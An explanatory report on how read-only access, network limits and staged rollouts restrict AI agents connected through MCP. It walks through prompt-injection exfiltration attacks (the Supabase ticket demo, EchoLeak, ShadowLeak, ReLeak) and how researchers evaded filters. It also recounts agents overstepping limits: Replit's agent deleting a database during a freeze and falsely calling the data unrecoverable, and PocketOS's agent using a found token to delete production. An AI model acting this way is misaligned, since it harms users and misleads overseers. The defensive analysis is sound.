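The support assistant has two untrusted inputs, incoming email and tickets that customers can edit. It reads six kinds of private material: customers' names, contracts, payment histories, other customers' emails, other customers' tickets, and engineers' internal fault reports. Three of its tools can write to outsiders. They send mail, comment on tickets and update customer records, which customers may be able to view online. That makes 2 × 6 × 3 = 36 routes by which an untrusted input could lead the assistant to send private material to an outsider.

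A fourth outward tool, such as one that posts to a public forum, would add 12 routes. Removing one of the existing three would leave 24. Removing all the write tools would eliminate every route only if none of the read-only tools can carry data out.

These numbers count possible routes for a leak and don't measure how likely one is. A leak is not 36 times as likely with 36 routes as with one, because all the routes depend on the same model, and a text that fails to misdirect it on one route will probably fail on others too. The routes also differ in how easy they are to use and in what they expose. Suppose that 95% of hostile texts arrive by email and the rest in tickets. If the company stopped the assistant from reading customers' tickets, it would remove one untrusted input and one private source. The count would fall to 1 × 5 × 3 = 15, but the change would block only 5% of the attempts.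 Only a count of zero is enough to determine the probability, because a leak of this kind can't happen without a route.

Long before AI agents, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed a similar count in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*. They counted a system's "attack opportunities" instead of its bugs or reported vulnerabilities, using three dimensions: targets and enablers, channels and protocols, and access rights. The count compares two versions of a system, such as the assistant before and after it gets a new tool. They treat a higher count as a sign that a successful attack is more likely, which is reasonable for ranking versions but doesn't give the probability of an attack succeeding.

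Later versions of the method give each part of the system a weight, which is the damage an attacker could do with it divided by the effort of reaching it. They measure damage by a program's privileges and effort by the access rights an attacker needs first. A tool that can delete any customer record and that an email from anyone can trigger has a very high weight. The weight falls if the tool runs only after an employee approves the call.

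The method adds these weights, but leak routes are counted by multiplying, because a leak needs all three parts at once. It was also designed for conventional programs, so it doesn't measure how readily a model follows planted text. A company would have to get that figure from tests such as Gray Swan's.

### Deletions without an attacker

Agents can also do damage without an attacker, and Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 such cases. Cyera sells data security products, and its count cannot give a failure rate without the number of agents in use. Three well-documented cases show more clearly which of the four factors went wrong.

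The first happened in July 2025 at Replit, a service on which people build and run software with an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying it out. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent already had access through Replit's own platform, so it did not need to find a credential. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The agent could still write to the database, so the freeze evidently depended on the model following instructions.

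The agent then told Lemkin that the data was gone for good. The technology blogger Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data. As The Stack points out, Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covers database changes. An agent's account is therefore a poor basis for estimating damage.

The second case involved Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs the course platform of DataTalks.Club and who described the incident, writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He managed both sites with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems and keeps a state file listing what it manages. Claude had advised him to keep the two sites separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10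 a month.

The deletion then came about in four steps:

1. Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the cloud account as empty and began to create duplicates of existing systems.
2. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. While the agent worked, he copied the old Terraform files to the new computer. The agent unpacked them and switched to the old state file, which listed the real course platform.
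4. The agent ran Terraform's command for deleting everything in the state file.

The command deleted the production database, the network and the servers about an hour after Grigorev had begun the deployment. The agent was using his AWS access, which covered all of them. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, with 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. Its automatic snapshots were deleted too. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

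A person was involved throughout this case. The agent said it would use Terraform to delete the resources, and Grigorev let it continue because the explanation seemed logical. He did not know that the state file had been switched, so his approval added little protection.

In the third and fastest case, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The deletion took nine seconds and a single API call to the hosting company Railway. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies, and some of them could not find the bookings of customers who had arrived to collect a car.

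The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy for tests, when it hit a problem with a credential. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes that it decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume and found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete production data. Giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the token covered the whole account, the broadest of four kinds of access Railway offers, and concedes that the company had not made the narrower choices obvious.

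Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours. Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since recovered all of PocketOS's recent data. Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* had earlier reported that the latest restore point was months old and that PocketOS could not fully recover its recent data.

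### What would have limited the damage

In the PocketOS case, one call deleted a volume that held the whole database. The simple formula does not fit this case because it assumes that each action changes one object. Neither a limit of 50 actions an hour nor an employee who noticed within a minute would have reduced the damage. For bulk actions, r must be the number of objects changed per hour, and a single action can change all of them.

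Even an agent that deletes files one at a time may be too fast for anyone to stop. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. That rate is equivalent to nearly 1.7 million an hour, compared with 1,000 an hour in the ticket example.

When deletion is this fast, a company has to rely on a smaller N or a smaller s. Railway offers tokens limited to a single environment of a single project, and a token for the staging environment could not have deleted the production volume. To reduce s, Railway now gives customers 48 hours to undo deletions made through its API, as it already did for deletions made on its website. API deletions used to take effect immediately.

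Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all got their data back, but Grigorev and Crane depended on copies they could not see. In both cases, the command that deleted the data also deleted the ordinary backups. An estimate of s should therefore count only copies that the agent's credential cannot delete. Grigorev now keeps such copies, and every night he restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works. In another case, the data may not have been recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* says that an agent with access to a production server wiped the finished season, and the show can't air.

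The three agents deleted the data through Replit's built-in tools, the command line and a direct request to Railway's API, not through MCP connectors. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server as a safer route because it offers a fixed set of tools, uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. His claim that an agent cannot "go rogue" there is too strong, because the agent could still misuse any tool on the list. The server also offers no protection if an older token with broader access is still on the user's computer.

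People who see connectors as a familiar access-control problem can point to the token's excessive rights and the backups that were deleted along with the data. A faulty script with the same token could have deleted PocketOS's database, and Abdelwahab notes that Railway's interface treated the agent's request like one from any deployment script. But a script would not have searched other files for a token after its own credential failed. Those who see a new security model can reply that PocketOS gave the agent a task in staging and the agent itself extended its access to production.

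### How often agents write

Published figures for how much agents write range from about 7% to 65%, mainly because they measure different things.

In *How are AI agents used?*, written for the UK government's AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) classified 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers as perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, or action tools, which change something outside the model. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads.

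Composio's *Agents @ Work* (2026) measures the traffic that agents send through the company's connections to other applications. In the week before its update of 18 November, 93% of requests were reads, 2.6% created something, 2.6% updated something and 2.0% deleted something. Atlassian, which makes the issue tracker Jira, reports that nearly a third of the tool calls to its MCP server are writes. The server receives more than five million calls each working day, so roughly 1.6 million of them are writes.

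| Source | What it counts | What it covers | Share of writes or actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein | Downloads of MCP servers, applied to every tool on the server | Public servers in two software package registries | 65% |
| Composio | Requests to applications | A sample of traffic through Composio | About 7% |
| Atlassian | MCP tool calls | Atlassian's own server | Nearly a third |

Stein had download data for 3,854 of the servers and assumed that each download meant one use of every tool on the server. If a server has six tools that write and four that read, each download counts as six writes and four reads, a 60% action share, even if the agent that installed it only ever reads. Stein's action share is therefore closer to a measure of what agents can do than of what they do.

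A few popular servers also strongly affect the action share when tools are weighted by downloads. On one of the two registries, 13 servers accounted for 79.3% of downloads. By number of published tools, the action share was only 36%. This figure measures the supply of tools, a limitation that Cohere's *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) stresses about its own, larger collection of 696,291 tools.

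Much of the growth Stein found came from tools that control a browser or a whole computer. Stein counts these as action tools, so a click that only opens the next page to read would fall in the same category as a click that places an order. The download data also leave out hosted connectors, such as those users add to Claude's web application. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show which tools developers try out. The software company's support assistant might not appear in them.

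The UK AI Security Institute's blog post *How are AI Agents used?* reports that the action share rose from 24% to 65%, while the institute's paper on the same study gives a rise from 27% to 65%. Several other figures also differ slightly. The blog post reports signs of AI assistance in 29% of servers, against 28% in the paper, and its count of payment servers stops in January 2026, a month before the paper's. The blog post probably used an earlier version of the data, though neither text explains the gap. The paper's 27% is the better figure to cite, and the choice barely affects the trend.

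Composio and Atlassian both measure actual use, and part of the gap between them comes from the kinds of application involved. Communication applications make up more than 40% of Composio's traffic, and agents mostly read there:

| Kind of application | Reads per write | Writes as a share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 1.8 | 36% |
| Code and issues | 6 | 14% |
| Customer relations and sales | 21 | 4.5% |
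| Tasks | 22 | 4.3% |
| Email | 44 | 2.2% |
| Calendars | 108 | 0.9% |

The kind of application cannot explain the whole gap between Atlassian's and Composio's shares of writes. Jira would belong under issues or tasks, and Composio's share for both is well below Atlassian's. The unit of counting may explain some of the rest, because an agent that pages through a long list of tickets makes many requests, while a single MCP tool call can combine several. The two companies' customers may also use agents differently. Atlassian has some interest in a high figure, since it presents its share of writes as a sign of success.

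For the support assistant, Composio's 36% figure for customer support is a better guide than its 7% average. The average also doesn't reflect how serious some of the writes are, since more than a quarter of them are deletions.

Coding agents are harder to classify. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, sorts their tool calls into categories that include executing commands, writing files and reading files. An executed command can do anything from listing a folder to deleting a database, as happened to Grigorev, so the category alone does not show whether the agent changed anything.

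Payments raise both s and the number of writes. Stein counted 47 MCP servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, and found a trend towards tools for cryptocurrency, which offers fewer ways to reverse a transfer.

An agent with write access can delete a volume on its hundredth call even if the first 99 were reads, so a low share of writes does not reduce the blast radius. The share does affect how well human approval can work. If an assistant makes 1,000 calls a day and an employee has to approve every write, the employee would face about 70 approvals a day at Composio's average share of writes and about 360 at its share for customer support. At one minute each, 360 approvals would take six hours.

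## What read-only access prevents and what it does not

If an assistant has read-only access, nobody has to approve its writes. Wentland argues for this approach in *Why I only build read-only MCP servers*. His servers can list, search and read, but they cannot create, update or delete. He runs Claude Code with its permission prompts off, in environments where it has no direct way to change a production system, and reports months without an unwanted action there. If an investigation shows that someone should file a ticket or change a setting, the agent drafts the text and he does the rest himself.

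Read-only access limits the damage an agent can do even when the model misbehaves. Wentland retells a Reddit user's account of Claude proposing to shut down a rented GPU machine, mistaking its own proposal for the user's consent, and destroying the machine along with hours of cached work. An agent with read-only tools could make the same mistake, but it would only produce text on the screen. Wentland concludes that an agent cannot change production at all if read-only servers are its only link to outside systems. This would also be true if the agent had read a planted email.

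The conclusion holds as long as the agent has no other way to write. Wentland warns that a command line, cloud tools or production credentials from another source would undo the protection. The PocketOS agent found its powerful token in an unrelated file, so reviewing the access PocketOS meant to give it would not have revealed the danger. An administrator has to check everything the agent can reach, including the files on the machine where it runs.

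### Integrity and confidentiality

Data has integrity if nobody alters it without permission, and confidentiality if it reaches only people allowed to see it. Computer scientists wrote separate rules for the two in the 1970s.

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote rules for confidentiality on military computers. A program may not read material above its clearance, and a program with access to secret material may not write to a less secret place. The rule on writing stops a dishonest program run by an honest user from copying a secret into a public file. Kenneth Biba's model for integrity reverses both rules. A program may not write to data that is more trustworthy than itself, and it may not read data that is less trustworthy, because bad input could corrupt what it does next.

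A read-only support assistant obeys Biba's rule on writing because it writes nothing, but it breaks his rule on reading whenever it opens a stranger's email. The customer records therefore stay correct, but the assistant's answers may be wrong. A planted email could lead it to tell an employee that a customer has a discount, and the employee might then enter the discount by hand. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct version, in which material that an agent can only read triggers a write through another tool.

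An assistant with read-only access can still in effect break Bell and LaPadula's rule against writing information to a less secret place, because a read request sends text to another system. If a request to an outsider's web server contains a customer's contract terms, whoever runs that server receives them.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the general difficulty. A customer lets someone else's program work on private data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data on. Even if the customer blocks files and messages, the program could encode the data in the bill for its services, which the program's owner also sees, or in how heavily it loads the computer, which another program could measure. An AI assistant can similarly encode private data in the address of a web page it requests.

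Read-only access strongly protects the integrity of records. It protects confidentiality only where a tool it removes could also send data out.

### Five places to enforce the limit

"Read-only" can refer to a label, a setting, a rule, a token or a database permission. Each requires a company to trust different people and programs.

| Place | What stops a write | Whom the company must trust |
|---|---|---|
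| Tool annotation | The host declines to call a tool without a read-only label, or asks the user first | The server's author to label tools truthfully, and the host to act on the labels |
| Server setting | The server's own code refuses the call | The server's programmers, and anyone who can edit the setting |
| Gateway rule | A checkpoint between host and server refuses the call | Whoever maintains the rule, and the server to do only what the approved tool's name or label suggests |
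| Token scope | The system that receives the token refuses the request | The authorization service that issues the scopes and the system that checks them |
| Database role | The database refuses to change the data | The database's programmers, and the administrator who set up the role |

A gateway also works only if the agent has no way round it.

### Why MCP treats its own label as untrusted

MCP has four true-or-false annotations that describe a tool's behaviour. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that does not modify its environment (default false). `destructiveHint` marks a tool whose changes destroy rather than add (default true). `idempotentHint` marks a tool that a client can safely call again with the same arguments (default false), and `openWorldHint` marks one that deals with outside parties (default true). A client should therefore assume that a tool without annotations may destroy data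 and reach the outside world. The MCP maintainers say that many servers ship without annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

Reviewers doubted the idea from the start. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a label it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every label from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title. The maintainers settled on calling all the labels hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for the official C# development kit, is stricter and tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on labels from untrusted servers.

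The server's operator writes a tool's read-only label, and the protocol doesn't check it against the server's code. A malicious server can label a tool as read-only and use it to delete files. Hosts mostly use labels to decide when to ask for confirmation, so the user would get no warning before the deletion. Labels are more useful on a company's own servers, where the company knows who wrote them.

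A tool can be correctly labelled read-only and still leak data. Fetching a web page normally changes nothing on the server, so a general fetch tool can carry the label. A host that runs all read-only tools without asking the user would then also run a fetch with customer data in the URL. The host could catch this by also checking `openWorldHint`, which indicates whether a tool may interact with external systems.

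### Google Cloud's deny rule and Salesforce's separate servers

Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* describes a rule that an administrator can apply to a project, a folder or a whole organization. The rule blocks calls to any MCP tool that lacks a read-only label. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, and the rule also covers tools that a provider adds later. The check happens outside the model, so planted text cannot create an exception.

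Google's platform enforces the rule, but the rule still depends on a label supplied by the server's author. That seems reasonable for servers that Google writes and runs. A gateway in front of third-party servers would need its own list of approved tools, which someone would have to check and keep up to date.

Salesforce offers separate servers instead. Its *Best Practices* lists one that only reads records, one that creates and updates them without deleting, one that only deletes, and one that does all of these. If the software company kept its customer records in Salesforce and connected the support assistant to the read server, the model would have no delete tool. Every call also runs with the permissions of the employee who authorized the connection, including limits on individual fields.

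These two controls leave a gap when an employee has permission to edit records. Only the choice of server stops the assistant from editing on that employee's behalf, so if the employee also connects the server with full access, the assistant can edit records. The company can prevent this by controlling which servers each user may connect, or by giving the assistant its own Salesforce user without edit rights.

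### Checks inside servers that failed

Several MCP servers for databases have had flaws in their read-only modes. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), a September security bulletin, reports that some statements could get past the read-only check in Amazon's server for MySQL databases. Apache's *CVE-2025-58337* describes a flaw in a server for the Doris database that let someone with a read-only account make changes. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59333* (2025), from the vulnerability list of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that a third server did not properly enforce its read-only mode. Amazon and Apache have released corrected versions.

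A check of this kind is hard to write if it has to work out a query's effect from its text, because database languages offer many ways to express the same action and the server's programmers have to anticipate all of them. Checking in the database is easier, because permissions can be checked when a statement tries to change a table. AWS calls its read-only mode "a best-effort safeguard" and names the database user's permissions as the effective boundary.

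Supabase, a company that hosts databases for application developers, builds its read-only mode on such permissions. According to Supabase, the mode runs queries as a read-only Postgres user and disables eleven other tools that make changes. But the mode is set by a parameter in the server's web address, which is usually stored in the host's configuration, so anyone who can edit that configuration may be able to remove the parameter. Windsurf's agent could edit such a file. A credential issued without write permission does not have this weakness.

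Administrators also need to check what a database role includes. AWS advises against giving the MySQL user the FILE privilege without an explicit need. This privilege can let a user write files on the machine that runs the database, even without permission to change any tables.

The safest arrangement is for the downstream system, here the database, to refuse writes from the assistant's credential, because it will then block them even if a label, setting or gateway rule fails. Those other controls are still useful because they spare the user needless prompts and keep the model from attempting calls that would fail.

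### The Supabase demonstration

In 2025 the security company General Analysis showed how a single MCP server could leak a private database table. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, summarizes the attack, which goes as follows:

1. An attacker files a support ticket that contains instructions for an AI agent.
2. A developer asks Cursor, connected to the Supabase MCP server, to list the latest tickets.
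3. Cursor reads the ticket, follows the planted text and queries a private table of integration tokens. It can do so because it uses a database role that ignores the rules on who may see which rows.
4. Cursor inserts the contents of the table into the ticket as a new message, which the attacker can read.

The stolen data left through a write to the database, the fourth step of the attack. Read-only mode would have blocked that write, and Willison notes that Supabase's documentation already recommended the mode. Read-only access works best in cases like this, where the setting that protects data integrity also blocks the only way to get data out.

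Read-only access would not have blocked the third step. Cursor would still have read the tokens, and they would have stayed in the model's context for the rest of the conversation. The host and its other tools would have determined whether the tokens went any further. Willison therefore still sees an "enormous risk" in connecting a read-only server to a database. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) also describes prompt injection as "the number one concern" in read-only mode.

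Supabase disputes some of the alarm, saying that it knew of no customer who had lost data through MCP and that MCP does not bypass the database's row-level security rules. That second claim is consistent with the demonstration, because the database enforces its rules but the role Cursor used was exempt from them.

Supabase tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and tested classifiers that look for dangerous content. Both reduced the risk without eliminating it. It now mainly advises connecting agents to test databases or anonymized copies instead of production data. That suits developers, but support staff need their customers' real records. A more useful fix for them is a database role that can read contracts and tickets but not the table of tokens, which they don't need to answer any support question.

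### Leaks from assistants that could only retrieve

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let data out without any write tool. Researchers at the company Aim Security found it in January 2025 and published it that June. Copilot could search an employee's mail and files but could not send email on its own. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like an ordinary business request.
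2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot's search brings the email into the context along with internal material.
3. Copilot follows the planted text and puts an image in its answer. The image's web address contains confidential details.
4. The chat window loads the image automatically, and the request for it delivers the details to the attacker's server.

The employee did not have to click anything. The researchers got past all three of Microsoft's defences. They worded the planted instructions carefully enough to avoid detection by a classifier, and they wrote links in an alternative format that a filter on Copilot's answers did not catch. The chat window could load images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request.

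Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), and reported no known attack on customers. It fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes some links and embedded images from incoming external content. Read-only access would not have fixed the flaw, because Copilot had used only its ability to read and answer.

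Amazon had responded more thoroughly to a similar leak. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon Q for Business, an assistant for companies, could leak data through links in its answers, and that Amazon stopped displaying links in response. The paper also describes an earlier Copilot flaw, from February 2024, in which the victim had to click a link that carried hidden data.

Later attacks on Copilot used other Microsoft services to fetch the address. Researchers at the security company Varonis developed SearchLeak, in which the victim clicked a prepared link and Bing's image search then sent out the data Copilot had found. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* reports that Microsoft has fixed the vulnerability.

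On 3 December 2026 the team behind EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, published three more ways to leak data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, under the name ReLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Copilot put confidential details in an image address that Bing fetched, created documents with addresses that Microsoft's background systems visited, or ran code that escaped its sandbox's network limits. Microsoft patched all three between September and November, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

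Only the image route leaked data through retrieval alone, because the other two required Copilot to create a file or run code. The document route is a warning for companies that want to allow a few seemingly harmless writes, since saving a new file in an employee's own storage led to a leak even though it destroyed nothing.

### How a fetch or search tool carries data out

A fetch tool takes a web address and returns the page. The address can contain almost any text after the site's name, and the site's owner can read that text in the server's log. If each customer's name and price take up 50 characters, a 2,000-character address can hold the details of 40 customers, so 125 fetches could send the site's owner the names and prices of 5,000 customers.

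The ShadowLeak attack used this route against ChatGPT's online research agent, Deep Research, when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email led the agent to collect sensitive data from the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The researchers reported success in every repeated test, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

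A search tool can leak in the same way if an outsider runs the search service or can read its logs. A lookup on an outsider's MCP server can also leak, because the server's operator receives the arguments of every call. If the software company replaced the support assistant's three writing tools with a web fetch tool, the assistant would still have 12 of its 36 possible leak routes.

### Closing the route

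The most direct remedy is to limit where requests can go. The Model Context Protocol maintainers write that anyone who needs a guarantee against leaks should use network controls or a sandbox, not a label. For the support assistant, the company could block all outside addresses except a short list, and stop the chat window from loading images or showing links. Data could still leak if the list included a service that fetches other addresses on request, as the Teams service did in EchoLeak.

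Limiting the assistant to a list of harmless sites may still leave a narrow channel of the kind Lampson described. Suppose the assistant may open any of 1,024 pages on an approved site, and an attacker can see which ones it opens. Each choice conveys 10 bits, so 13 visits are enough to leak a 128-bit key. Stealing contracts in bulk this way would take far longer, and a limit on the number of visits would make it impractical.

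Network limits also have to cover the machine that sends the request. In ShadowLeak, one of the AI provider's servers sent it, so the traffic might not appear in the logs of the employee's browser or computer. A company's own firewall cannot block such a request, so the company has to rely on the provider's controls or avoid giving the same agent access to both a mailbox and the web.

The second option is to separate sessions. One conversation can read private data but cannot send anything outside, while another can search the web but cannot see private data. The Model Context Protocol maintainers give an example of a more flexible rule, in which the host blocks tools that reach the outside world once a conversation has accessed private data. An employee could then ask the assistant to research a customer's industry online and then read the contract, but not in the reverse order. The web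 pages might still contain planted text that distorts the answer. Sessions that share a memory are not really separate, because the assistant could save a contract to memory in one and send it out from the other.

For developers who control the whole system, Supabase suggests CaMeL, which divides the work between two models. A privileged model controls the sequence of calls, and a quarantined model handles untrusted data. This makes it much harder for text in an email to affect where data goes, but developers have to build the application around the division.

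A company can also limit the data an agent could leak. Salesforce lets administrators build a tool on a fixed query that returns only chosen records and fields, so a contract lookup can leave out payment history. A capability like the one Hardy proposed would restrict the lookup further, to the customer whose case is open, but employees who compare several customers' contracts would then need a different tool.

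## The case for starting with retrieval, and what rollouts show

Most companies want their assistants to eventually do more than look things up, so read-only access is often the first step in a staged rollout, where a company gives an agent narrow permissions and gradually widens them. The software company could let its support assistant search tickets, mail and contracts for three months while staff make every change themselves, and then decide whether to let it comment on tickets.

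The first argument for this order is that early mistakes do less harm. Suppose the assistant confuses two customers with similar names. While it can only read records, an employee gets a wrong summary and may well notice. Once it can update them, the same mistake puts one customer's address on the other's account. This benefit applies only to mistaken changes, because a leaked contract does as much harm early in the rollout as later.

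An early, restricted deployment also lets operators see what the agent does when it gets stuck. When a credential failed, the PocketOS agent found another one. Operators who had read the logs of such a deployment might have noticed this behavior and removed the stray token before an agent could use it to delete anything.

Logs can also help a company decide whether to grant the next permission, if they record the right evidence. Thousands of successful searches are weak evidence of how well the assistant would close tickets. A better test is for the assistant to propose each closure and an employee to decide and carry it out. If staff review 300 proposals and find no serious error, the true error rate is below about 1% at the 95% confidence level. Reviewing 3,000 proposals without finding one lowers that limit to about 0.1%, and takes 60 working days at 50 proposals a day. The calculation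 assumes that later tickets resemble earlier ones. This is reasonable for honest mistakes but not for planted text, because attackers look for unusual cases.

### The six agencies' guidance

The six government agencies recommend a rollout of this kind in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. Their advice on "progressive deployment" has three parts:

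- Organizations should deploy in phases, with access and autonomy increasing at each phase, and restrict the available actions where necessary, for example with limited interfaces or a sandbox.
- They should increase an agent's independence gradually and keep human oversight and understanding in step with it.
- They should evaluate the agent continuously, and use the results to decide when to widen its scope and when to take back access or autonomy after failures.

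Access and autonomy can change separately. If the support assistant gains the right to close tickets but an employee approves each closure, it has more access but no more autonomy. If the company later drops the approval step, the assistant gains autonomy but no new access. A company that changes both at once will find it harder to work out which change caused a problem.

The agencies also recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and a way to return to an earlier version known to work. Neither measure undoes what the agent has already done, so the agencies also ask organizations to classify actions by how reversible they are.

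The guidance sets no thresholds for moving from one phase to the next. It also limits tasks more strictly than most companies would accept. Taken literally, the limit would rule out the support assistant even with read-only access, because the assistant reads payment histories, but it would allow an assistant that searches published manuals. The agencies suggest that organizations first consider whether they could drop or simplify a repetitive process.

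The agencies want organizations to handle agents within existing security frameworks because they consider AI systems to be fundamentally IT systems. But they add that rules designed for people do not always carry over to autonomous agents.

### From 13 read-only servers to four risk tiers

Cloudflare has described in unusual detail its own move from letting agents read data to letting them write it. In April 2026, Thakur, Roe-Meschke and Bhatia reported in *The AI engineering stack we built internally* that one internal portal connected 13 MCP servers with more than 182 tools for systems such as GitLab, Jira and Google Workspace. The portal connected 27 servers by the time Cloudflare announced WriteGuard, which InfoQ (2026) covered in August.

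All 27 servers began read-only, according to Roe-Meschke and Johnson. Employees could have an agent search tickets, code and the company wiki, but not change them. People in engineering, product, design, sales and customer success then asked for tools that could take actions. Cloudflare built WriteGuard before it expanded write access, and assigned every tool to one of four risk tiers. The last column of the table applies those tiers to the support assistant.

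| Tier | Cloudflare's examples | Support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Search issues, view the status of a build | Look up a contract |
| Minimal impact | Add a reaction, mark a notification as read | Mark an email as read |
| Contained write | Add a comment, update one field of an issue | Comment on a ticket |
| Critical | Merge code, start a production deployment, delete records in bulk | Delete customer records in bulk |

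WriteGuard lets reads pass unchanged, and it labels and logs contained writes such as comments. The merge tool is in the critical tier because a merge at Cloudflare usually triggers a deployment, and the company wants a person to make that decision. Each tool also has an on-off switch separate from its tier, and Cloudflare has switched the merge tool off for agents. If an agent calls it anyway, WriteGuard blocks the call before the tool's code runs and records the attempt.

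Such records could be the best evidence from a staged rollout, because they show how often an agent tried to exceed its limits, and those attempts did no harm. Cloudflare has not published the count.

The company put these checks on the server side because it could not rely on confirmation prompts in the client. Prompts work differently across applications, and users can disable them. A shared layer also saved its engineers from building the same controls into each server.

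Roe-Meschke and Johnson's sample configuration switches on the tool for sending email and classes it as a contained write, the same tier as adding a comment. This makes sense if the tiers rank tools by how much they can break. But email can also carry data out, and a tier describes one tool at a time, so a company that copies the tiers would need another rule for combinations such as the lethal trifecta.

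In the early months, when Cloudflare was trying out read-only connectors, its agents were already writing code by another route. In the 30 days before the April post, 93% of the research and development staff used AI coding tools, which can edit code without an MCP server. The four-week average of merge requests, or proposed code changes, had risen from about 5,600 a week to more than 8,700.

Cloudflare also has a product to sell. *Give agents write access. Keep control*, its sales page for WriteGuard, calls the layer "battle-tested" on the company's own servers. The account is good evidence that a company of about 6,100 people can work this way. But neither that page nor the engineers' post gives incident rates from before or after, so we can't tell whether the read-only start prevented any harm.

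### Vercel and ChatGPT

Other vendors have followed the same sequence. Vercel (2025), the hosting company, launched its MCP server on 6 August 2025. The first version could search documentation, list projects and fetch deployment logs. Vercel kept it read-only to prevent accidental changes, allowed only AI applications it had approved to connect, and showed a consent screen for every connection. It also advised users to confirm each step and warned that other connected tools could pass data outside Vercel.

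Less than a year later, on 23 July, Souphanthong (2026) announced in *Vercel MCP can now deploy code* that an assistant could use the server to deploy to a new or existing project and return a link that anyone could share. An agent with this access could also publish private data on a web page. By 15 September, Vercel's list of tools included categories for purchases, domains, environment variables (where developers often keep credentials) and firewall settings. The list leaves out a few actions, such as importing private encryption keys, which Vercel says need credentials or permissions the server does not support. The remaining limits are therefore partly technical and are not evidence that Vercel judged those actions too risky.

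At first, ChatGPT could only read and summarize content from connected office applications, according to AI Productivity. In March, The AI Report (2026) described new write actions, including creating Google documents and calendar events. Both newsletters say these actions are off until an administrator enables them. OpenAI announced Slack actions for organizations in its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* on 19 June 2026. ChatGPT could already search Slack, and with the administrator's permission it can now also join channels, create reminders, upload files and edit the user's profile.

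OpenAI lets administrators choose in advance whether to enable all new actions an app gains, only those that read data, or none. Enabling only read actions prevents a product update from giving a read-only app write access unnoticed. However, the builder of a workspace agent, a shared agent made for a particular job, decides which actions it has and when it asks for approval. An administrator who checks only the settings for ordinary conversations could miss an agent that can write data.

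These histories are weak evidence for staging as a safety measure. A read-only version is quicker to build and easier for a customer's security staff to approve, so companies would probably release it first even if they learned nothing about risk from it. Neither Vercel nor OpenAI has explained what it observed during the read-only stage that justified the next one.

Much also depends on whether read-only is the default. GitHub's MCP server has an optional read-only mode, and in March 2026 the Model Context Protocol maintainers reported that about 17% of users enable it. Some of the other 83% certainly need write access, but the figure suggests that few people will start with read-only access if they have to turn it on themselves. According to the maintainers, developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes, while large companies want more detailed risk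 labels than MCP has.

### From reading well to writing well

An agent with read-only access can have a clean record because it had no way to take more harmful actions. When it gains a tool for closing tickets, it makes choices that the earlier logs don't cover, and planted text that used to produce only a strange answer can now produce an action.

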